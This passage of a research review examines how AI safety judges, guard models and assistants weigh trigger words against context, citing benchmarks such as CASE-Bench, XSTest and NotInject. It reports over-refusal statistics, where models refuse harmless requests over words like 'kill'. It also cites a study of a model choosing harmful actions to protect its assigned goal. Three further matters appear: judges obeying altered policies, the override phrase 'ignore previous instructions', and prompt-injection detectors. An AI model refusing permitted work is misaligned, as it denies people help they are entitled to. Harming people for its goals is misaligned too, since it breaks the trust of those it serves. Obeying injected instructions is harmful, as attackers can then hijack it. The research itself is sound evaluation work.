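Several of the slur experiments changed the author, the definitions and the instructions together. A simpler design gives a model the same text twice and changes only the context. Any difference between the two verdicts, beyond random variation between runs, then shows that the model reacts to context. To show that the model relies less on words, an experiment would also need to swap the words.

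### Requests with a safe and an unsafe context

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 requests in 45 categories from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of potentially unsafe requests. Each request comes with two contexts, one meant to make answering safe and the other to make it unsafe. The contexts include details such as who is asking and why. They are based on contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it and which norms apply.

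About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, so one person's opinion could rarely change a label. That could easily happen in the studies of online comments, which used three or five raters per condition.

Context had a large effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001). But the team wrote these contexts to change judgments, so the result doesn't show how often context matters in ordinary use, where it changes few labels.

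But context didn't always change people's judgments. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which reuses the data, leaves out four categories for this reason. People judged every request about child-related crimes unsafe in both contexts, and their labels didn't shift significantly for requests about evading the police, producing explicit non-sexual content or promoting social stereotypes. In these categories, a model that ignores the context may still agree with people.

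Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between people and models, particularly for commercial models in safe contexts. Those models were too strict, since they objected to answers that people considered safe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page gives the share of verdicts on which seven models matched the human majority:

| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% |
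| Llama 3 70B | 86.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (based on Llama 3 70B) | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% |

Commercial models are at both ends of the table, so the problem can't be attributed to commercial models in general. The figures combine safe and unsafe contexts, so they don't show whether a model's errors came from being too strict or too lenient. They also combine three ways of getting a verdict: a direct yes or no, a score from 1 to 10, and the probability the model gives to each answer. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

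A short calculation shows what these percentages imply about the use of context. Let *s* be the share of requests on which the human majority gives different labels in the two contexts. A model that ignores context gives the same verdict both times, so it is right exactly once on each of those requests. Its agreement can therefore be at most

1 − s/2

If the majority label changed with the context on every request, a model that ignored context would agree with people 50% of the time. Such a model could match GPT-4o's 77.8% only if the label changed on at most 44% of requests, and Claude's 89.5% only if it changed on at most 21%. The contexts were designed to change the label, so most or all of the tested models probably used them to some extent.

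The models may not have used the contexts well. A context that mentions an authorized laboratory or a wish for revenge contains keywords of its own. A model could react to those keywords without working out how they bear on the request, and its verdicts would still often be right. One way to check for this is to attach each context to a request it wasn't written for.

### Harm that depends on the user

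Context can also make a text harmful even when none of its words are alarming. Suggesting a one-day fast is harmless for most people but dangerous for some people with diabetes. A judge that relies on trigger words would have no reason to flag this suggestion, and neither would a careful judge with no information about the user.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested this with questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts. They collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness, isolation and access to help. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the user in a profile.

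Without a profile, replies scored about 5 ("safe"). The same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users with medium vulnerability, health scores fell by about one point and finance scores hardly changed. Scores for users with low vulnerability were between 5 and 6.

The low-vulnerability results are a partial control, because those scores would also have fallen if adding a profile made the evaluator stricter regardless of its content. But the evaluator might still subtract a couple of points whenever a profile mentions debt or chronic illness, whatever the reply recommends. To rule this out, Kempermann and colleagues would have needed to test whether replies that specialists considered safe for the vulnerable user still scored high. They also didn't check the evaluator's scores against human ratings, and they warn against trusting the exact size of the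 drop.

In a second experiment, the team added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. Professionals ranked the facts by their relevance to safe advice, and ordinary users ranked them by how likely they were to mention each one. With either ranking, even when the question included several relevant facts, an evaluator with the user's whole profile still rated the advice as less safe than an evaluator without it did.

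Giving a judge the user's profile doesn't guarantee that it will notice the danger. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* is a test in which the right answer varies from user to user. According to Alloula and colleagues, guard models missed many of its unsafe cases, even though they had received the user profiles.

### Explaining unfamiliar terms

Alloula and colleagues ran the most extensive experiments of this kind on LLM judges. They tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models trained specifically to assess safety. All are older than today's best models. The team measured how often a judge's verdict changed:

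sensitivity = share of requests where f(x, c, s) ≠ f(x, ∅, s)

steerability = share of requests where f(x, c, s′) ≠ f(x, c, s)

Here *x* is the request, *c* is an explanation of something in the request, and *s* and *s′* are two safety policies. Both measures count wrong changes as well as right ones, so the team also reported accuracy or F1.

To test sensitivity, the team had annotators write 194 English requests, 61 of them unsafe, that use words or refer to events from after July 2024. The training data for many of the judges ended around then. The requests were meant to be impossible to judge without knowing the new meaning. Annotators also wrote a short explanation of each term. For example, they explained that "Bombakhalas" describes something crazy that is about to finish.

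The explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With explanations, Command A and Llama 70B became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so supplying explanations can partly make up for a cheaper judge's weaker knowledge. Some judges already reached an F1 of up to 0.67 without explanations. Their training may have covered some of the terms after all, or the rest of the sentence may have contained other clues.

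The gain could come from trigger words in the explanations rather than from a better understanding of the words in the requests. One request, about a neighbor's child, uses "LeBron", the name of a basketball player, as slang for a sexual act. The request contains no sexual word, but the explanation does. A judge that only searched for sexual words would miss the request on its own and catch it with the explanation, so its reliance on keywords would raise its F1.

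A control experiment makes it unlikely that judges were only reacting to alarming words in the explanations. The team shuffled the explanations so that each request came with one written for another request. If alarming words alone had driven the judgments, this should have caused many new mistakes, but F1 barely changed for most judges. They apparently took some account of whether an explanation concerned the request they were judging.

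The control also shows a weakness in counting changed verdicts. The judges that changed their verdicts most often after a relevant explanation also tended to change them most often after an irrelevant one. Nemotron, a specialized safety model, ranked first for both on both of the team's datasets, so part of its apparent sensitivity must be instability. The difference between the two rates would better measure how much a judge uses an explanation's content.

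Explanations did not consistently help on a second dataset of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The annotators explained local slang and events, but judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of the prompts. Alloula and colleagues think most judges already knew the local terms. The dataset's makers also designed only about half of the prompts to need local knowledge and did not require the terms to be new, so explanations had less to correct.

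An unchanged verdict can also be right. "Learn Chinese" is recent sports slang for telling a player to go and play in China because they aren't good enough. One request is a question about whether the phrase means that everyone will soon be speaking Chinese. No judge changed its verdict after reading the explanation, and Alloula and colleagues treat this as a lack of sensitivity. But the question looks harmless on either reading, so even a judge that understood the explanation would have had no reason to change its verdict.

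### Changing the policy

Alloula and colleagues also compared their standard policy with two altered ones. The first allows any mention of self-harm and bans any mention of sexual content. The second bans every mention of a sensitive category, so even a question about where to find help for self-harm counts as unsafe.

On the multilingual prompts, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Even if all of those changes were correct, they made at most about a third of the required changes.

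Removing the policy altogether changed accuracy against the standard policy's labels by no more than 0.02, because the standard policy resembles the rules that companies train their models to follow. High agreement with human labels is therefore poor evidence that a judge uses its instructions. An operator who writes a detailed policy could get good results on a standard test even if the judge mostly ignores that policy.

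The judges weren't simply bad at following rules. Under an absurd policy in which only ball sports are unsafe, most judged more than 95% of texts about sports and other topics correctly. Most also followed the policy on the multilingual prompts, where that meant calling seriously harmful requests safe. The exceptions were Tiny Aya, Nemotron and the two Claude models, which each got more than 15% of those requests wrong.

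An operator might well prefer the exceptions, because resistance to a new policy is a safeguard if an attacker wrote it, though it is a defect if the policy is legitimate. A judge that calls a request for child abuse material safe because its prompt mentions only ball sports is following instructions, but anyone who can edit the prompt can disable its protection. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information.

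In another experiment, the team removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" from the prompt and asked judges to sort requests into Category 1 and Category 2. The definitions were otherwise meant to be the same. Under the altered policies, judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often with the neutral labels as with the original ones. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to act as cues that make a judge fall back on what it learned in training.

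However, more changes didn't always mean better judgments. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the two classes. Guessing would score 50%. Each cell gives the result with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then the result with "1" and "2".

| | Standard policy | Self-harm allowed, sexual content banned | Every mention banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2, 68.1 | 57.5, 68.1 | 54.1, 55.9 |
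| Multilingual requests with replies | 72.6, 70.8 | 68.9, 69.3 | 68.4, 49.4 |
| Requests with new terms | 66.4, 67.5 | 62.5, 64.3 | 63.4, 62.9 |
| Requests with new terms and replies | 65.7, 63.8 | 66.8, 69.0 | 62.1, 69.4 |

Under the altered policies, the neutral labels raised accuracy in six of eight comparisons. In one of the other two, accuracy fell by 19 points to the level of guessing.

The neutral labels may not account for all of the improvements. The original prompt defines unsafe requests as "high-severity" ones and then describes severity for each topic. The version with neutral labels directly defines each category for each topic. This removes a step, and the simpler instructions could have helped regardless of the labels. A cleaner test would keep the neutral version's wording and replace "1" and "2" with "unsafe" and "safe".

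### Strong beliefs and constant shifts

Alloula and colleagues explain both sets of results by the strength of a judge's prior beliefs, meaning what it would conclude without the new information. The judge has one belief about what a request means and another about whether that kind of content is unsafe. An unfamiliar slang term leaves the first belief weak, so an explanation can change it. Safety training makes the second belief strong for subjects such as sexual content, so a sentence in the prompt has little effect. A judge has no strong belief about whether mentioning footballs is dangerous or what "1" stands for.

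Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine a belief with new evidence, shows how this could work. The odds of harm are the probability that a request is harmful divided by the probability that it isn't. With context,

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(strength of the evidence)

Suppose an explanation multiplies the odds of harm by ten. A request that the judge rated 30% likely to be harmful rises to 81%, while one rated 2% likely rises to only 17%. If the judge flags anything above 50%, only the first verdict changes, even though the evidence was equally strong in both cases. An unchanged verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge ignored the context.

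Word frequencies give this account some independent support in the case of explanations. Alloula and colleagues measured how common each request's words are in FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and used the rarest word as a rough guide to what judges were likely to know. Verdicts changed more often for requests with rarer words. About 25% of the words in the English requests with new terms were missing from the word counts, compared with about 3% in the multilingual prompts. Word frequency doesn't capture new meanings of common words such as "LeBron", and judges changed their verdict on that request 38% of the time.

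The evidence for strong beliefs about policies is less direct. The team infers that beliefs are strong where judges fail to follow a new rule, then explains the failure by the strength of the beliefs. A better test would measure a judge's probability of answering "unsafe" before it sees the new rule, then check whether the verdicts that don't change are the ones whose initial probabilities were furthest from 50%.

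Two studies of moral choices measure probabilities before and after a change of context. The models in these studies choose between actions rather than labeling texts, but the pattern is relevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm. They then added an explicit statement of the benefits, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person at risk. For example, smuggling illegal medicine for a stranger became smuggling it for one's own child.

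Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average willingness with the added context against its average without it. The slopes were close to 1 for all three kinds of context, so strict models shifted about as much as permissive ones.

The comparison is between models' averages, so it doesn't show that every dilemma shifted equally. A survey of 132 people on 20 dilemmas also found shifts of similar size, 8 to 12 points. But people responded most to a close relationship, while most models responded most to a statement of the benefits, so a model can be about as sensitive to context as it should be and still respond to the wrong things.

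Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, compared individual cases within one model, Qwen2.5-32B. In each of 94 conflicts, the model had to choose between a harmful action that would protect its goal and a refusal that would sacrifice it. They presented each conflict first in a few lines and then as part of a fictional story. The margin *d* is the log of the odds that the model chooses the harmful action, so it is positive when the model prefers harm. The best-fitting line was

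d_story = −7.53 + 1.10 × d_short

The slope is close to 1, so the story moved the model towards refusal by a roughly constant amount. If a conflict has a margin of 5 in the short version, the line predicts a margin of about −2 with the story, which changes the choice from harm to refusal. A margin of 10 falls to about 3.5, so the choice is still harm. The line predicts a change from harm to refusal only when the short-version margin is between 0 and about 6.8.

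A constant shift like this raises the threshold without improving discrimination. If context shifted harm judgments in the same way, a model could stop wrongly flagging a request to kill a Python process while still giving the word "kill" as much weight as before.

The size of the shift varied, though, so some conflicts looked worse relative to others once the story surrounded them. A constant shift would have kept the 94 conflicts in the same order, for a rank correlation of 1, but the actual correlation was 0.69. The model may have used details of the stories, or its choices may have been sensitive to their wording.

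Changes unrelated to harm can also shift a model's choices. When Jaipersaud and Creager kept the stories the same but asked the model to act by calling a software tool instead of describing its action in a sentence, the share of harmful actions rose from 48% to 74%.

### Scenarios that should make a request harmless

In conversations, the context that makes a request harmless may come much earlier. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces two sets of prompts for studying over-refusal. XSB has 340 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "destroy my inbox before Monday morning", and 240 harmful prompts for comparison. MS-XSB has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Most of these prompts would be unsafe alone but are meant to be safe in their scenario. In one scenario, the user is learning German and wants a translation of a question about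 buying weapons on the dark web. Another is set in a world where people kill by magic.

DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 4% of the harmless XSB prompts, Llama 3.3 refused 5%, DeepSeek-Coder 21% and the image-and-text model Qwen2-VL 27%. The paper's text gives 57% for Qwen2-VL, but that is its rate on role-playing prompts alone. Refusals were much more common in MS-XSB and increased as conversations went on. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the prompts in the first five turns and 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% in turns 6 to 20.

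In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model received the scenario's description only in the first turn. After that, its input was the current prompt and up to four of its own earlier replies. By a late turn, the input might contain nothing to show that the user was learning German or that the killing was magical. A refusal would then be reasonable, because the prompt would appear unsafe without that context. This may explain the refusals more simply than Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models lose track of context.

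Comparing the two prompt sets doesn't show that longer conversations cause more refusals, either. The XSB prompts are harmless without a scenario, but most of the MS-XSB prompts are not, so MS-XSB should produce more refusals even in a single turn.

The team also ran MS-XSB without context. Full compliance generally fell, as it should, but in three of the four models, full refusals stayed about the same or fell slightly. Only DeepSeek-Coder refused far more often, in some comparisons by more than 40 percentage points. Many of the scenarios are technical, and the team suggests that a coding model is more likely to help when the context makes this clear.

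Developers may also intend some of the refusals in these scenarios, because people who want dangerous instructions often ask for them as fiction or as a translation exercise. A refusal counts as an error if the answer wouldn't be as useful outside the story, as with instructions for a spell, but not if it would be, as with a working recipe for a poison.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a more direct kind of context, an instruction to ignore a particular trigger word. They located the word with SHAP, which picked out the words that people had marked as triggers 82% of the time. Across four Llama models, average compliance rose from 90.2% to 93.0% for harmless prompts and from 50.3% to 52.6% for harmful ones. The models became somewhat more lenient towards both, but refusals of harmless prompts fell by a larger proportion, so the models may also have become slightly better at telling the two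 apart. The effect is still small for an instruction that names the exact word to ignore.

### Identities as new trigger words

Information about a person can make a model refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to classify texts as a person with a given identity would. The 15 identities were based on gender, race, religion and disability. The models had to rate how offensive or polite a text was, or decide whether one sentence followed from another.

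With an identity in the prompt, models refused 14.7% of the offensiveness questions, 5.6% of the politeness questions and 1.4% of the logic questions. On the offensiveness questions, adding an identity raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate from almost zero to 13.2%, and Llama 3 8B's from about 9% to 23%. The texts came from the same collection in both conditions, so the identity was enough to make these models refuse questions they would otherwise have answered.

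The rates also varied by identity. Averaged over models and the two more sensitive tasks, they were highest for a Black person (14.7%) and a white person (12.3%), and lowest for a man (4.3%) and an able-bodied person (4.2%). The high rate for a white person suggests that many models react to any mention of race, not just to mentions of groups that are often abused.

The context added in harm-judgment experiments can itself contain trigger words. An experimenter who adds "the author is a Black woman" to help a model interpret a slur may also make the model more likely to refuse. The same problem could arise in the slur experiments with biographies whenever a profile names an identity.

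Some of these refusals may be sensible. Asking a model what a Black person would find offensive invites a stereotype, and the model might decline for that reason without having judged the text harmful. The team counted refusals by searching for opening phrases such as "I cannot", which doesn't distinguish these refusals from those where the model judged the text harmful. The refusal rates may not carry over to prompts that say who wrote a text, because those prompts don't ask the model to answer as a member of a group.

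The problem also shrank in many newer models. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness questions, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1%. However, refusals increased from the first to the second generation of Gemma. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the choice of model and task affected refusals more than the identity did, and they think earlier research overestimated the effect of identities.

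### Harm that gets lost in long inputs

Adding text can make a model overlook harm as well as reinterpret it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of unrelated sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Both recall and precision fell. Precision may have fallen because a smaller share of the sentences were harmful, but the drop in recall means the models missed more of the harmful ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser call this dilution.

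Long inputs made the models less prone to false alarms. When Llama 3 judged sentences from one dataset individually, it found 98% of the toxic ones but flagged 37% of all sentences, although only 11% were toxic. In long lists, it flagged a share much closer to the true share, but it was often wrong about which sentences were toxic.

An experimenter could mistake lower word reliance in a long prompt for better judgment. Suppose replacing a slur with a neutral word changes a model's score by 0.5 when the post stands alone and by 0.1 when the post follows several pages of conversation. The model may have improved its judgment by using the conversation to work out what the slur meant, or it may have attended less to the post without judging it any better.

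Adding harmless text around harmful text doesn't seem to remove the advantage of obvious words. In inputs of about 1,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), where a quarter of the text was harmful, the models found explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm, which often contains no abusive word. People may also find explicit harm easier to recognize, so this doesn't prove that the models relied on vocabulary. Still, models can miss implicit harm in a long input, as keyword filters already do.

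These lists are artificial because the surrounding sentences were unrelated to the harmful ones and couldn't help to interpret them. The three models also have only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger models may handle the same lengths better. But the risk is easy to test for in any model. If context helps a model understand what it reads, the model should keep finding implicit harm as the effect of a trigger word shrinks. If it misses more implicit and explicit harm, the added text is probably just making harmful sentences harder to detect.

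## Experiments that keep the context fixed and change the words

The most direct way to test how much single words matter is to control the words and keep everything else the same. In most of these experiments, researchers give the model a request with no added context and keep, add or replace an alarming word.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest in 2023 to measure how often assistants refuse harmless questions that sound harmful. It has 250 such questions, in ten groups of 25. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke" for the drink. Others contain a figure of speech ("kill time") or ask about killing something people may legitimately kill, such as weeds. The team also wrote 200 harmful counterparts, changing the original questions as little as possible, and many pairs share the alarming word.

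Team members sorted the replies by hand. A partial refusal mixes refusing with answering, as when a model objects to "killing time" and then suggests ways to pass the time.

| Harmless questions | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original standing instructions | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without them | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
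| Mistral 7B, without them | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Llama 2 did worst on questions that named a harmless setting, such as a video game. With its original instructions, it fully refused 24 of these 25 questions and partly refused the other. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply mentions the context, so the model had processed it and still refused.

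Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words or phrases. This fits many of Llama 2's replies, but XSTest can't show how many refusals the alarming words caused, because it has no third version of each question with a neutral word in the same place. Removing the standing instructions also cut Llama 2's full refusals by more than half, although the questions stayed the same. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 were of questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 seems to have refused these because of the kind of information requested, not because of a violent word.

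### How often models refuse harmless requests now

Recent commercial models almost never refuse XSTest's harmless questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of these questions, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests that look unsafe.

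XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its questions or on similar ones. Its questions are also single sentences whose harmless meaning is obvious to a person. Some FalseReject requests may be more debatable, and refusing those may not be a mistake. Either way, a low refusal rate on XSTest is weak evidence that a model has stopped over-refusing.

Open models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 of them, mostly from older generations, on OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Refusal rates ranged from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7% for Airavata, a model from India. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8%, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that the newer Qwen3.5-4B refused 89% of a subset of OR-Bench called Hard-1K. Refusal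 rates depend on the test set as well as the model, so these two Qwen results are not directly comparable.

Developers publish refusal rates in system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and risks. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.06% for that model, 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a later card, Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Yet Opus 5 was one of Jordan's six models, so it must have refused at least 15% of the FalseReject requests. Anthropic's harmless requests are probably easier to recognize as harmless than FalseReject's.

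The trend is not uniform either. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 over-refuses more than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tasks related to cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A higher threshold for refusing would produce both results without any better understanding of the requests. All these rates come from single requests, and refusals were more common in the long conversations described earlier.

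Group names may still act as trigger words in some open models. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that group names alone can trigger refusals. But prompts about different groups also differ in content, so isolating the effect of a name would require an experiment that changes one word at a time.

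### Adding one word

Zhang and colleagues ran such experiments on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the first, they inserted an unrelated word, such as "bomb", into a request. They took the requests from a collection of harmful prompts and chose ones that the models often answered, since a model that always refuses can't refuse more often. The table covers 130 prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. It shows how often each model refused the original prompts and by how many percentage points the added word raised that rate.

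| Model | Original | Word at start | Word in middle | Word at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | +2 | 0 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | +21 | +12 | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | +34 | +21 | +46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | +10 | +8 | +29 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | +9 | +7 | +18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | +7 | +4 | +11 |

Refusals rose even when a model could identify the word as out of place. In a separate conversation, the team asked each model to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Qwen3.5-27B did so confidently for 127 of 129 prompts with the word at the end, but its refusals of those prompts still rose by 49 points. How confidently Qwen3.5-4B named the word had almost no relation to how much its refusals rose.

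The evidence suggests, however, that a model can identify a stray word when asked and still treat it as part of the request when answering. A follow-up experiment added ten words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 ordinary harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The model's refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher with these words than with neutral ones. In nearly 99% of the refusals, it addressed the added word as part of the request. It may have taken a sexual term at the end of a question as an instruction about the answer, which would also explain why words at the end had the largest effect in most models.

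The size of the effect is hard to interpret because a request followed by an unexplained slur is ambiguous, and a person might hesitate over it too. The ten words were also extreme cases that the team had selected from a list of more than 70,000. Still, the request before the added word was harmless and complete, so a model that could ignore irrelevant words would have answered it.

### Replacing one word

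The second experiment avoids stray words by replacing a word that belongs in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts from Hard-1K that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that seemed to have no influence on refusals changed the rate by at most 2 points.

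The control matters because a model whose answers are partly random will sometimes answer a question it has just refused. This would lower refusals after either replacement, so it can't explain the difference between them. But the team searched each prompt for its most influential word and replaced that one, so the result is a measure of the strongest trigger word's effect rather than of a typical word's.

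The main weakness is that some replacements changed the meaning. GPT-6 Luna, a language model that had no part in the rewriting, judged that only 61% of the edited prompts still made the same request. A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted 79%. They accepted 86% and 97% of the control edits, respectively, so the trigger words were harder to replace without changing the meaning. Among prompts that both models accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. This range is a better estimate of reliance on words than the full range of 3 to 28 points, though no person checked the meanings.

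Replacing a word left most refusals in place. In a second version of the experiment, which chose the words by a different method, Qwen3.5-27B refused 90% of the original prompts and 61% of the edited ones. The remaining refusals may have come from other trigger words in the prompt or from its topic. The same method lowered refusals of XSTest's harmless questions by 1 to 13 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in seven of the eight models.

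### A shared direction inside the models

Zhang and colleagues also looked at what a harm word does to a model's internal numbers. They paired 24 harm words with neutral ones of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden", and appended all 48 words to each of 96 prompts. This is a crossed design, because every word appears with every prompt. For prompt *p* and word pair *w*, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began its reply and subtracted the state with the neutral word from the state with the harm word. They then split this difference into four parts:

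Δ(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average difference over all prompts and pairs. A(p) is the part of the difference specific to the prompt, B(w) is the part specific to the word, and I(p, w) is the part that neither explains alone. The last three terms average to zero over the whole grid.

In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the differences, and individual words accounted for 15%. "Bomb" and "illegal" thus moved the internal state in largely the same direction, despite their different meanings. When the team tested words and prompts it had not used to calculate μ, the harm word still moved the state along that direction 95% of the time.

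The team tested whether this movement causes refusals by changing the internal state directly. Pushing it along the direction raised refusals of the original prompts by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Pushing it the opposite way on prompts with an added harm word undid 41% to 92% of the extra refusals. Pushes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

The direction reflects context as well as keywords. The two parts that depend on the prompt, A and I, together made up 55% of the squared differences, so the effect of a harm word varied a lot with the text around it. In XSTest, "kill" was the top trigger word in both the harmless questions and their harmful counterparts, but a prompt's position along the direction distinguished the two groups with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.998. The models had combined the word with its surroundings, but could still refuse harmless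 requests because of the word.

The strength of a trigger word also depends on the kind of prompt it is added to. The team ranked 71,583 words by how far each moved Qwen3.5-4B along the direction. "Hack" ranked above 99% of words when added to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, but above only 49% when added to ordinary prompts. The rankings for the two kinds of prompt had a correlation of just 0.32. A fixed list of trigger words would therefore describe even this one model poorly.

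### Single reassuring words

The team also tested 24 hand-picked words that might make a request seem more acceptable, adding them to prompts one at a time. The words fell into six groups, including authorization, education, professional use and fiction. No group reliably lowered refusals. The largest drop, 2.9 points for fiction, was well within the range of chance, and words suggesting containment raised refusals by 7.5 points.

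These words are no substitute for context. "Authorized" at the end of a request doesn't specify who gave permission or for what, whereas the situations in *CASE-Bench* described who was asking and why. A careful reader would have no reason to change a judgment after seeing the word alone, and a model that became more willing to answer would be relying on a keyword. The result therefore isn't evidence against describing a real situation. It also doesn't prove that models ignore uninformative words, because the team's search of the vocabulary found others that lowered refusals despite having no bearing on whether a request was harmful.

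None of these experiments tested whether describing a situation weakens the effect of a trigger word. Testing that would require the design described earlier, which varies both the word and the context. Experiments that add or replace words require only a model's replies, so researchers could run them on commercial models too.

### Guard models and the number of trigger words

Guard models also have trigger words, which depend on what the models learned to detect. Some detect prompt injection, which is hidden instructions in a text meant to take control of an assistant. Attackers often write "ignore previous instructions", so "ignore" can become a trigger word. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, give the example of a programmer who asks whether a warning in some code is safe to ignore. ProtectAIv2, then a leading detector, labeled the question an attack.

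To measure such errors, Li and Liu created NotInject. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary requests, and had a language model and three people with security expertise remove unsuitable ones. GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences with the 113 remaining words. A third of the sentences contain one of these words, a third two and a third three. The four open detectors they tested correctly classified fewer than 60% of the sentences.

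Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight guard models that detect harmful content in general. The table shows the share of harmless sentences each model flagged.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
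| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The eight models' combined false alarms rose from 3 on sentences with one trigger word to 8 on those with two and 25 on those with three. Only Granite Guardian's increase is clearly larger than chance would produce, because each column covers just 113 sentences. Qwen3Guard's 3.5%, for example, is four sentences. The sentences with three trigger words are also different sentences rather than longer versions of the others, so something besides the number of trigger words may have made them harder.

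The low rates don't show that guard models have improved since 2024, because the detectors with under 60% accuracy specialized in prompt injection. Most of the models with low rates detect content such as violence and hate speech, for which "ignore" is a weak warning sign. Violent words affect them more. WildGuard wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the NotInject sentences (5 of 339), but 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito.

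A false-alarm rate of zero can also have different causes. Two of the three versions of ShieldGemma that Lek and colleagues tested missed most harmful texts at the standard threshold, so their average F1 on six general test sets was only about 0.35. LLaDA-Guard, which the team built, is more impressive because it had both no false alarms on NotInject and the highest average F1 (0.85).

Lek and colleagues also showed the guards XSTest prompts a tenth at a time and recorded how the estimated probability of harm changed. In several models it jumped from low to nearly 1 when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. A sudden jump can be correct, because one phrase can settle what a request is about. It is more worrying if the estimate stays high even after the rest of the sentence reveals, for example, that the card belongs to a fictional character.

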